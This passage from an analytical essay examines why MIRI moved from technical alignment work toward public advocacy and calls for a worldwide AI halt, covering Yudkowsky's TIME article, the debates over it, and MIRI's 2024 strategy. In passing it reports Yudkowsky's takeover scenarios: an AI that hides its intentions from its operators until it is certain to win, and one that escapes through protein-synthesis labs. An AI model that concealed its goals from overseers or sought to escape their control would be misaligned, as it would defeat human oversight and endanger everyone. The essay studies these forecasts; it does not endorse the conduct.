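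The participant pointed out that public hostility had slowed human genetic modification by far more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. He concluded that public fear was powerful and that nobody could steer it.

He was wary even of quiet approaches to officials. He could imagine national-security staff explaining to their foreign counterparts that stealing and running another country's AI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch. But he asked people to talk to him before trying this, because it could easily backfire. He was more interested in secrecy inside companies. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers withhold discoveries without losing promotions, and he wanted to work with a few trusted people on machine-learning projects that nobody would publish.

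This conversation is stronger evidence against a simple pessimism explanation than MIRI's silence about politics in 2020. An organisation may not mention an option because it hasn't thought of it, but Yudkowsky had considered a public campaign when he was already very pessimistic, and he argued against it. Several of his reasons concerned how the public and officials would react, which, according to the receptivity explanation, is what people changed their minds about.

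### A slide, an edge and a fall

Someone in the same chat asked how likely a "hard" takeoff was, given that language models did not seem about to improve themselves. Yudkowsky replied that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position had been in their 2008 debate. He said that surprisingly simple designs had produced systems that generalised, and that these improved quickly when developers gave them more computing power.

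But he also concluded that if scaling alone could take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, AI might stay there "for a while" before it began to redesign itself. He wasn't sure that this helped, and he still thought that an AI significantly better than people in all respects would obviously tend to improve itself explosively.

He explained the distinction further that month to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk. They settled on the image of a slide that leads to an edge, with a fall beyond it. The slide is the period in which developers improve a system by scaling it up, and the fall is the system's rapid ascent to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident only about the fall. He had no firm view of how fast the slide would be, or whether a system would still be on it when it went over the edge.

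This is the closest he came in these years to expecting a gradual takeoff, and a supporter of the takeoff explanation could reasonably cite it, since a gradual takeoff would give governments something to observe. But Yudkowsky did not expect them to see the dangerous part. He told Tallinn that an AI able to understand its operators would hide its intentions and wait until it was almost certain to win. For the AI, this might take millions of years of thought, but people would notice nothing unusual until they all died within a few seconds.

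The conversations with Tallinn were part of a larger series that MIRI arranged in late 2021, after Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky, had begun debating him on Discord with Soares as moderator. Ngo claimed that the early writings on self-improvement had relied too much on a powerful abstraction and too little on the messy ways such abstractions apply to the real world. He was persuaded by Christiano's case that substantial progress would come before any intelligence explosion.

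Christiano himself joined later, and he and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that would separate their views, which was difficult because both expected AI to keep improving and disagreed mostly about the last stage. They settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 per cent chance, and Christiano gave it about 8 per cent. A gold medal so soon would be well ahead of the smooth trends Christiano expected. When he restated the bet in early 2022, he said losing it might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 50.

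In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours Yudkowsky's view by two to one. This is weak evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics years before any takeoff. It matters more for MIRI's turn that Yudkowsky was still arguing for a fast takeoff at the end of 2021, against the best-known defender of a gradual one, and that neither man persuaded the other.

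### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment, and that people should therefore stop attaching their feelings to survival and try to improve the odds a little. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, this is

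log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Raising p from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds and earns a person about one "bit" of dignity. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 per cent earns about the same, although humanity remains just as doomed for practical purposes. The measure rewards work on problems that look hopeless, provided the work improves the odds.

Yudkowsky didn't propose a political campaign, though even one with a tiny chance of success could have qualified. He asked readers to keep believing what the evidence supported, behave ethically and be ready for an unexpected opportunity. He warned that desperate schemes usually do harm, and that wailing about doom in the streets would make belief in the danger look foolish.

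He had changed his mind on one point since September. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people and that, like everything else he had tried, it hadn't worked. There were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He now thought people should be free to discuss the danger plainly, even if others reacted badly. This removed one of his objections to alarming the public, but he was defending honest conversation and still asked nothing of governments.

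The date and the title left many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky was serious. In a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that the title was a joke, but the pessimism was real and MIRI had not given up. Bensinger recommended helping AI researchers think more clearly about the problem, trying new approaches to alignment and building teams that could exploit a breakthrough. Neither his list nor Yudkowsky's post called for legislation.

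Bensinger also gave figures showing that pessimism at MIRI varied over time and among staff. The *Financial Times* had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit and the understanding of some important people impressed him. He later lowered his estimate again, partly because the political situation had got worse. When Bensinger surveyed MIRI's researchers in 2021, five replied, and they put the chance of a drastically worse future because of misaligned AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five people are too few to represent the staff, but evidently not everyone shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The 2014 figure also shows that one of MIRI's leaders could think success very unlikely for years without turning to the public.

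*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the April post, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the logarithm of its odds of survival. The disagreement was over how researchers should motivate themselves. The reply objected mainly that Yudkowsky's way of thinking was depressing and would make people work less well.

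In June 2022 Yudkowsky followed with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect general AI to kill everyone. One is that researchers have to align a dangerously powerful system on the first attempt, since a failure leaves nobody alive to try again. Yudkowsky also thought people couldn't simply decide not to build general AI, because the hardware was widely available and the algorithms kept improving. If the most powerful actors all held back, they would only delay the disaster until weaker ones could cause it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

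He mentioned this worldwide stop to show how little ordinary restraint would achieve, and did not ask anyone to bring it about. He wanted readers to be able to find the fatal flaws in an alignment plan without his help. In 2023 he asked governments for something very close to the stop he had treated here as out of reach.

### Soares on Covid and warning shots

The most direct discussion of governments in this period was *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). In early 2021, Soares had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He saw this as practice for AI. His test was whether they could get a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them.

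Soares thought a ban on gain-of-function research should be much easier to win than restraints on AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments often paid for the research themselves, and in his view its only backers were half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet by the autumn of 2022 the campaigners for a ban had achieved "approximately nothing". Soares concluded that if Covid had not produced a ban, an AI accident probably wouldn't either.

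He considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI might go well with only small and imprecise help from governments, a view he admitted he didn't understand. The second was that governments might have ignored the campaigners because they were young and unknown, and might listen in twenty years when the same people were senior advisers. He had some sympathy with the second view, but he wanted its supporters to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

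One commenter objected that a single failure proved little. Governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had also dealt with the Y2K computer bug, tracked asteroids and, in the Nunn–Lugar programme, paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, sometimes before any disaster happened. The commenter thought a government's response depended on factors such as whether the harm was sudden and whether decision-makers felt personally threatened. A defender of Soares answered that restraining AI was harder than any of these tasks, so a government would have to do better than any government ever had. Others thought a government might do well at a hard task and badly at an easier one, which left perhaps a 10 per cent chance of sensible action on AI.

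In his exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky had used the example of 11 September to argue that bureaucracies treat a catastrophe as an opportunity to expand their budgets and powers, and that it is much harder to get them to take a particular useful action. A government could respond energetically to an AI accident without making superintelligence any less likely to kill people.

The more serious weakness in Soares's evidence is that it isn't clear how hard anybody had tried. One reader noted that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns or even the policy papers behind the "valiant effort". Another, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found policy easy to influence and was disappointed only that so few people were trying. A third wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant law, and Soares was judging after less than two. Covid was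 also an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because scientists had not established that the virus came from one.

The Biden administration had planned to spend $30 billion on pandemic preparedness, and Congress dropped the money. A commenter who knew something of the episode thought the advocates had enough friends in the administration to get the item onto the agenda but too little grassroots support to protect it. If the commenter was right, the episode was a reason to campaign more widely, but Soares took the Covid experience as a reason to rely less on governments.

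Soares's argument matters for the takeoff explanation because a gradual takeoff is supposed to make governments useful mainly by giving them warning shots to learn from, and he expected them to learn little. Even if he had believed in October 2022 that takeoff would last ten years, he would have had little reason to turn to politics. One commenter linked a prediction market that gave only a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The AI incidents of 2026 were a better test than Covid of how people respond to warning shots.

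### Grace on the option nobody discussed

Two months later, in December 2022, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared extinction had paid so little attention to slowing AI down. She described the conversation around her with a mock dialogue in which some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people and that they aren't delusional.

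Grace had no fixed view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea. She complained that people were less ambitious about politics than about technical alignment. They put great effort into alignment despite its enormous difficulties, but treated a political difficulty as a reason to stop thinking.

She had collected many of their reasons. Some feared that a slowdown would give the lead to less careful companies or countries. Some had friends at the AI companies and didn't want to become their opponents. Others thought regulators were too ignorant, or that it was absurd to hope to convince even AI professors of the danger. She also suspected that some people had less respectable motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI, not wanting to look like Luddites, or associating "slow down AI" with terrorism.

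Only one of these reasons concerns takeoff speed, and it counts against the takeoff explanation. Some people told Grace that fast progress now would make later progress smoother, perhaps because it would leave less room for a sudden jump. For them, wanting a gradual takeoff was a reason to leave AI companies alone.

Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, to show that such restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, despite having no explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. She also described measures milder than a global treaty, such as persuading researchers to work on something else, agreeing on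 precautions in advance or restricting the supply of computing power.

These examples show that people can slow a technology, but most of them are weak evidence that a permanent worldwide halt is possible. A country that abstains from cloning loses little if another goes ahead, whereas one that abstains from powerful AI may fear losing its security and, on Yudkowsky's view, gains nothing if anyone else continues.

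Grace and Yudkowsky had both used the genetic modification of humans as an example. Grace saw it as a success for restraint, while Yudkowsky had complained that public hostility blocked the good uses as well. The difference depends on what one wants from a delay. Crude public opposition is a much bigger problem for somebody who hopes to run a careful AI project during the extra time than for somebody who just wants the research to stop.

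### Whether hope had already run out

MIRI's pessimism came well before its campaign. Soares gave up on the main programme in December 2020 and Yudkowsky called the situation grim in September 2021, but MIRI dates its new wave of public outreach to early 2023. Even its newsletter lapsed after July 2022, as MIRI (2024) noted when reviving it. Strong pessimism was therefore not enough to make MIRI appeal to governments or the public until either something else changed or the pessimism deepened.

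A supporter of the pessimism explanation can argue that people turn to politics only after they give up on the alternative, and that MIRI had not quite given up on technical work. There is good evidence for the second claim. In 2020 many at MIRI, including Soares, still hoped to rescue some of the failed research. Yudkowsky spent much of the 2021 chat on how to prepare for a breakthrough. In April 2022 Bensinger still thought that crucial good news, if it came at all, was most likely to come from alignment.

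The 2021 chat partly supports this reply. Yudkowsky had feared that a frightened public would obstruct a project able to use a breakthrough, and the less he expected a breakthrough, the less that risk mattered. But his other objections did not depend on how hopeful he was about alignment. He had asked what a delay was for, and predicted that officials would respond to public fear by trying to build general AI first. To overcome those objections, he needed a use for the time a halt would provide and some reason to think that governments would stop rather than race.

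## The TIME article of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months AI had become a topic of everyday conversation. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency. In a profile of him, TIME (2023) reported that he no longer thought people could make AI safe and had decided to tell them not to make it at all, starting with the *Bankless* interview. He told the magazine that he had "expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he "doubled down".

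The magazine's reporter writes that Yudkowsky started speaking in public because he was pessimistic. Yudkowsky says he did more of it because the reception was friendly. The reception was the more recent factor, since his pessimism went back to at least 2021.

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that did well on exams written for people. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in TIME the same day with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he had not signed because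 he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

It is plausible that TIME invited the article, but the evidence is second-hand. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, claimed to know from a TIME staff writer that the magazine had approached him. Another pointed out that TIME had commissioned an illustration of circuits forming a mushroom cloud and listed the piece among its editor's picks. The illustration shows that TIME wanted people to read the article, but a magazine might do the same for an unsolicited piece. An invitation would support the receptivity explanation, because it would mean an editor had already decided that readers would take Yudkowsky seriously.

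### Why six months would not help

While the letter was concerned with AI that could compete with people, Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens after AI becomes smarter than them. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen at which level of ability, so a laboratory might "cross critical lines without noticing". A company could miss the important threshold even if the takeoff lasted ten years. Speed affects how serious the mistake is, since outsiders might still notice and intervene if the next stage were slow and did visible harm.

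Yudkowsky's next claim was about alignment, not takeoff. He expected that a superhuman AI would, by default, neither do what its makers wanted nor care about sentient life. He thought such care was possible in principle, but that nobody knew how to produce it in systems made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". One LessWrong reader objected that researchers had already worked out how parts of these networks function. Another replied that it was hard to think of any technology its builders understood less.

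Yudkowsky then argued that people would completely lose a conflict with such an AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. He wrote that the AI would get out through laboratories that make proteins to order, as in his 2008 scenario, and that everyone would die "shortly thereafter".

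A fast takeoff helps this step more than any other, although the AI needs only a large enough advantage, however long it took to acquire. A sceptic on LessWrong objected that the comparisons ignore humanity's enormous advantage as the incumbent. People already control the factories, power stations and weapons. They would have no time to use them in a fast takeoff but might in a gradual one, unless the AI hid its intentions until it was ready, as Yudkowsky had told Tallinn to expect.

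Yudkowsky also repeated his argument that nobody would get a second attempt. This argument depends only on the failure being irreversible, and extinction over ten years would be as final as extinction overnight. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff would more naturally object that developers will first make survivable mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky's phrase "first really critical try" allows for earlier, less critical tries, but he didn't discuss how much developers might learn from them.

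The last part of Yudkowsky's argument was that a six-month pause would be too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. This estimate is only a loose analogy, since the age of a field is a poor guide to how long its hardest problem will take, but six months would be far too short even if the work took five years. He also knew of no plan for using the six months. He said that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

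He turned to outsiders because he thought people inside the industry were stuck. He wrote that many researchers believed they were heading for a catastrophe, but each thought that resigning would not stop the others. The rest of humanity therefore had to solve the industry's collective action problem for it. Someone could accept this reasoning whether they expected a takeoff of several days or several years.

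Some readers who took the danger seriously disliked the article's certainty. One complained that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify stating flatly that everyone would die. The same reader objected to Yudkowsky's use of an email in which his partner described seeing GPT-4's test results on the day a child called Nina lost a tooth. Yudkowsky presented their grief for Nina's future as "the insider conversation", but the reader thought it reflected only one insider, whose views were at the extreme end of the range.

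### What he asked governments to do

The article contains a list of measures. Yudkowsky wanted governments to:

- halt new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train their most powerful systems;
- set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it over the years as training algorithms become more efficient;
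- make immediate multinational agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving elsewhere;
- track all GPUs sold;
- be less afraid of a shooting conflict than of a breach of the moratorium if a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike";
- make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI comes before preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

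Yudkowsky could imagine one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without internet text and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters. He also wrote that if the United States acted first, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to need everybody's cooperation and is therefore impossible. Two of the measures address that problem, since governments can look for large clusters and track chip sales. The falling ceiling responds to his old worry that building a dangerous AI gets easier every year. MIRI's later draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also limits the scale of training. It isn't clear how well chip controls would work. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing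 AI Developments Isn’t Enough* suspected that home computers and cryptocurrency farms already held enough old GPUs to build new training centres.

The threat of airstrikes deals with the problem of a single defecting country, because a coalition willing to destroy that country's data centres no longer needs its consent. Yudkowsky confirmed this on Twitter after the article appeared, writing that a plan which needed every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable. In 2021 he had said that cooperation between major governments would only buy a little time unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In the article he asks them to accept nearly that risk. His view of what a halt would take had hardly changed in eighteen months, but he was now willing to ask for one.

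None of the measures depends on a gradual takeoff. Governments would not wait for a warning shot or for AI to reach some agreed level, because Yudkowsky thought nobody would recognise that level. He could therefore ask for a halt without assuming that governments would get years of warning. The list doesn't prove that he still expected a fast takeoff, since someone who expected a gradual one could also doubt that anyone would recognise the level.

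### The airstrike sentence

Much of the press coverage focused on the proposed airstrikes. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* summarised the proposal as airstrikes on "any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", although Yudkowsky had written of striking the data centre. Futurism said, in its own words, that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". TIME's profile made the proposal sound milder than it was. It described agreements that would allow strikes "in the case of violations", but Yudkowsky also wanted to allow strikes on countries that had never signed.

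Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum objected to what he had actually written. They argued that killing people is violence whoever orders it, and that calling for a preventive war is calling for violence even if there are good reasons for it. They also denied that bombing a country outside the treaty would count as enforcing it, since that country had agreed to nothing. A commenter on the forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that hasn't attacked first. Governments had not signed one even to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which many experts had expected to go much further than it did. Another critic noted that Israel, India and Pakistan, which stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, developed nuclear weapons without facing military action.

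The most thorough critic doubted that the threat would work. The critic imagined Xi Jinping announcing that AI was about to destroy humanity and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI, or China would bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 per cent. Americans would suspect a bluff, and giving in would invite another ultimatum. They would be more likely to speed up their AI research and hide the data centres. The threat would then make nuclear war more likely without making AI any safer. A hostile AI could also exploit the policy by faking evidence of secret clusters. The critic also thought it wrong to bomb a country such as Uganda for training a medical AI in defiance of a treaty it had never joined. And if most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war, they could try sanctions, cut off chip supplies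 or spend trillions on alignment instead.

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that all politics rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail, and if they try to escape, somebody may shoot them. He said an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had stated these harms openly so that opponents could argue honestly that a halt was not worth them. He also distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force, and thought ordinary people mean the latter when they say they oppose violence.

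Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. He said he meant that a coalition should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He thought it would be safer to announce this well in advance. Otherwise Russia, for example, might build the data centre in the mistaken belief that the coalition would back down, and the coalition would bomb it anyway. He blamed this kind of misunderstanding for both world wars. Several defenders added that governments would try diplomacy and economic pressure first, and that firm treaties usually make fighting less likely.

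Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter who had raised the legal objection replied that no treaty had authorised the raid and that it was unlawful, though the commenter agreed with Israel's decision. A defender noted that Israel had also destroyed a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007 and that neither raid led to war. But in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the raids are weak evidence of how Russia or China would respond.

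Whether the threat would work matters more than whether to call it "violence", because both sides understood that governments might end up killing people. In the example of Xi's ultimatum, Americans have only his word that he is afraid. A coalition that had already closed its own data centres would have given much better proof of its fear. It might still fail to persuade a nuclear power that thought the danger imaginary, and Yudkowsky's reply does not remove the risk of war in that case. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. A critic who put it below 20 per cent called the plan "absolutely insane", but granted that it made sense for somebody as sure as Yudkowsky. Others thought a 10 per cent chance of extinction was enough to justify the plan.

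The choice between sanctions and airstrikes depends partly on how fast takeoff is expected to be. Sanctions often take years to change a government's behaviour, so they are a good substitute only if the AI in the data centre would take years to become dangerous. Someone who expects no warning has a reason to destroy the data centre before anybody uses it. If takeoff is expected to be gradual, the airstrikes are therefore harder to justify than the other measures, which governments could adopt whatever speed they expect.

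### Laughter at the White House and a survey of readers

On 30 March, a day after the article appeared, a reporter brought it up at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies him as the network's correspondent Peter Doocy. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. He then quoted an expert from MIRI as predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, and Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?"

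Jean-Pierre answered several times that a "comprehensive process" was under way. She referred to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published in October 2022, and said that officials had seen the letter. She didn't respond to Yudkowsky's argument and moved on by thanking Doocy "for the drama". The exchange shows that a journalist could now raise the prediction at a White House briefing, but it is hardly evidence that officials were ready to act on it.

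MIRI later said that it was pleasantly surprised by the reception and that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. That ranking reflects only how many people opened the page, and some of them presumably did so because the article mentioned airstrikes. One LessWrong commenter described a less favorable reception inside the industry, reporting that the prevailing reaction at a leading AI laboratory was that Yudkowsky had come across as "an unhinged lunatic".

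The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of AI risk, measured the effect on readers in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and gave each group of 50 one of seven articles or videos about the danger. Participants answered the same questions before and afterwards. In one open-ended question, they listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, in order of probability. The Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology".

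By this measure, awareness rose in 48 per cent of those who read Yudkowsky's article. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 11 percentage points, the largest increase among the seven items, and their concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An *Economist* item had slightly larger effects on awareness (52 per cent) and concern (1.5 points). The Observatory also tested a Fox News video about the White House's response. Viewers' average estimate rose by about 8 points, but the median moved much less, so a few people may account for most of the change.

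These results show that the article did not simply repel its readers, as some of Yudkowsky's allies had feared. The results don't support a ranking of the seven items, because in a group of 50 the difference between 48 and 52 per cent is two people. Participants also gave their second answers just after reading an article about extinction, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects and relied on self-reports.

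Its figures from before the reading may be more useful for explaining MIRI's turn. The share of participants who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from about 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80 per cent of participants in every group had heard of the program.

### "Maybe we should not build AGI, then"

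Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the AI industry first heard that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause extinction, they said perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner reaction than any he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. He thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was, instead of being told that a six-month pause would fix it.

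His own words support the receptivity explanation. He changed his mind about how ordinary people respond, and mentioned no change of mind about takeoff. His evidence was weak, since he had it second-hand and didn't say how many people were involved. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum sent the article to four friends who had no connection with AI or effective altruism. Two of them accepted the need for caution more readily than the article's argument for it. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everybody but thought it wise to slow down drastically, given what experts believed. The other wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

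People who agree that something should not be built may still do nothing to stop it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt that warnings of extinction will mobilise the public: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The paper is about what moves people to act, so it is compatible with the Observatory's finding that an article can raise concern for long enough to be recorded in a questionnaire. Yudkowsky needed much more than concern. He wrote that governments would accept such a large demand only if policymakers realised that their own children would otherwise die.

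He did not expect that to happen. He wrote in his addenda on Twitter that he had spent twenty years trying to make other options available, and that he still expected everyone to die. When a LessWrong reader later described the article as a milestone in MIRI's move towards policy, Yudkowsky answered that he was not very optimistic about policy and that "there is just nothing else left". By then he considered technical work almost hopeless, so even second-hand reports of sensible strangers could make asking governments for a halt look like the better option.

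## The strategy and communications plans of 2024

Yudkowsky had explained his own turn to public communication in a few remarks. MIRI explained its decision as an organisation on 5 January 2024, in a strategy update by Malo Bourgon. Bourgon had managed MIRI's daily operations for years before he succeeded Soares as its head in June 2023, after a trial period that began in February. Soares became president.

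### Policy ahead of research

In the update, MIRI lists three objectives it adopted in 2023. The first is policy. MIRI wanted to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. The second is communications, which Bourgon describes as a means to the policy objective. The third is research, including alignment and work that supports the other two objectives. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on.

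MIRI kept some alignment research going, but it had become more doubtful that this work would succeed unless governments gave the field more time. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" (simulating a person's brain on a computer), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

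Enhancing human intelligence gave the halt a purpose. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that a delay was worthless if everybody died at the end of it. Enhancement would take a long time. One commenter on the update thought that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations, though another was more hopeful about editing genes. MIRI also thought enhancement would be easier to regulate than AI, because its risks are far lower and officials could more easily recognise success. They would struggle to tell when AI had become safe to build.

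### Two changes of mind

Bourgon writes that a worldwide agreement is so obviously difficult to reach and enforce that, until recently, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution, in which an aligned AI would help stop the spread of dangerous ones. MIRI then became less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and more hopeful about its communications because of their "moderate success".

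He traces the change to three developments in 2023. One was that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. They already had short timelines, but now found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms, presumably by spending more on existing methods. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also attributes this surprise only to "some" of the team, so it isn't clear whether it included Yudkowsky or Soares.

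The other two developments concern people's reactions. The public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected, and their responses were "pretty reasonable". Bourgon mentions the reception of Yudkowsky's *Bankless* interview and TIME article. The Overton window had also moved among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, had publicly warned of the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon also found more interest at a Senate forum on AI that year than he would have predicted in January.

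Even so, he thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan was even less likely to work. MIRI says it turned to policy both because policy looked more promising than before and because the alternatives looked worse. But Soares and Yudkowsky had already lost most of their hope in research by 2021, and they still thought politics was less promising than looking for a technical breakthrough. MIRI's increased hope for politics therefore probably explains much of the 2023 change, even if the increase was small.

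### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

The update reports an autumn 2023 poll that asked most of MIRI's researchers when they expected AGI, as defined by a market on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most predicted less than ten years, but one researcher's answer of 52 years raised the mean.

These answers are about when AGI will arrive and don't address the speed of takeoff. The update also includes no earlier poll, so we can't tell from it whether the researchers' timelines had shortened. But the median makes the new strategy look odd by Yudkowsky's old standards, because he wrote in 2008 that a campaign to win over a majority takes decades. If AGI was nine years away, such a campaign would probably finish too late, unless the public was already much more willing to listen than he had assumed.

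The update reports no change of view about takeoff speed. Bourgon was writing for readers "already reasonably familiar" with MIRI and the risk, many of whom had followed the debates with Hanson and Christiano, so he had less reason to omit the subject than he would have had in a document for senators. He also described a belief MIRI had abandoned, that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and wrote that if a "stereotypical" MIRI belief turned out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it and move on. The expectation of a fast takeoff was as stereotypical as any of MIRI's beliefs. If its leaders had given it up, and especially if that was why they turned to governments, the update was the natural place to say so.

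Outsiders had not noticed a change either. In May 2024 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, summarised MIRI's argument in a comment on its communications plan. In his version, an AI rapidly "fooms" until it can do almost anything, then kills everyone. He admitted that MIRI would object to details. A former MIRI researcher replied that many of the summary's claims could be changed completely and the outcome would still be bad. This suggests that at least one person close to MIRI did not think the argument depended on a foom.

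### The off-switch

MIRI still wanted the moratorium that Yudkowsky had described in TIME, but it thought governments might not yet have the will to impose one. It therefore proposed a second-best aim, which it called an "off switch": the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decide they must. According to the communications plan, this would require international controls on computing power and a quick procedure for using them.

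The off-switch is the closest match in the 2024 documents to what the takeoff explanation predicts. Bourgon wrote that precedents set now might be useful if people became more alarmed later, for instance after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. MIRI was therefore preparing for a warning shot, although Soares had argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't achieve much.

However, a person can prepare for a warning shot without expecting a gradual takeoff. Weak systems can cause a serious accident in the years before a takeoff, and a government with an off-switch could use it then. The sooner the takeoff would follow the accident, the more a government gains from having the controls ready, because it would have less time to design them or negotiate with other countries. The plan does assume that some alarming event will come before the point of no return. If the first alarming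 event is a takeoff that lasts a week, nobody will use the switch in time.

### The communications plan of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had joined MIRI to run its communications, published the communications plan at the end of May. Its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late".

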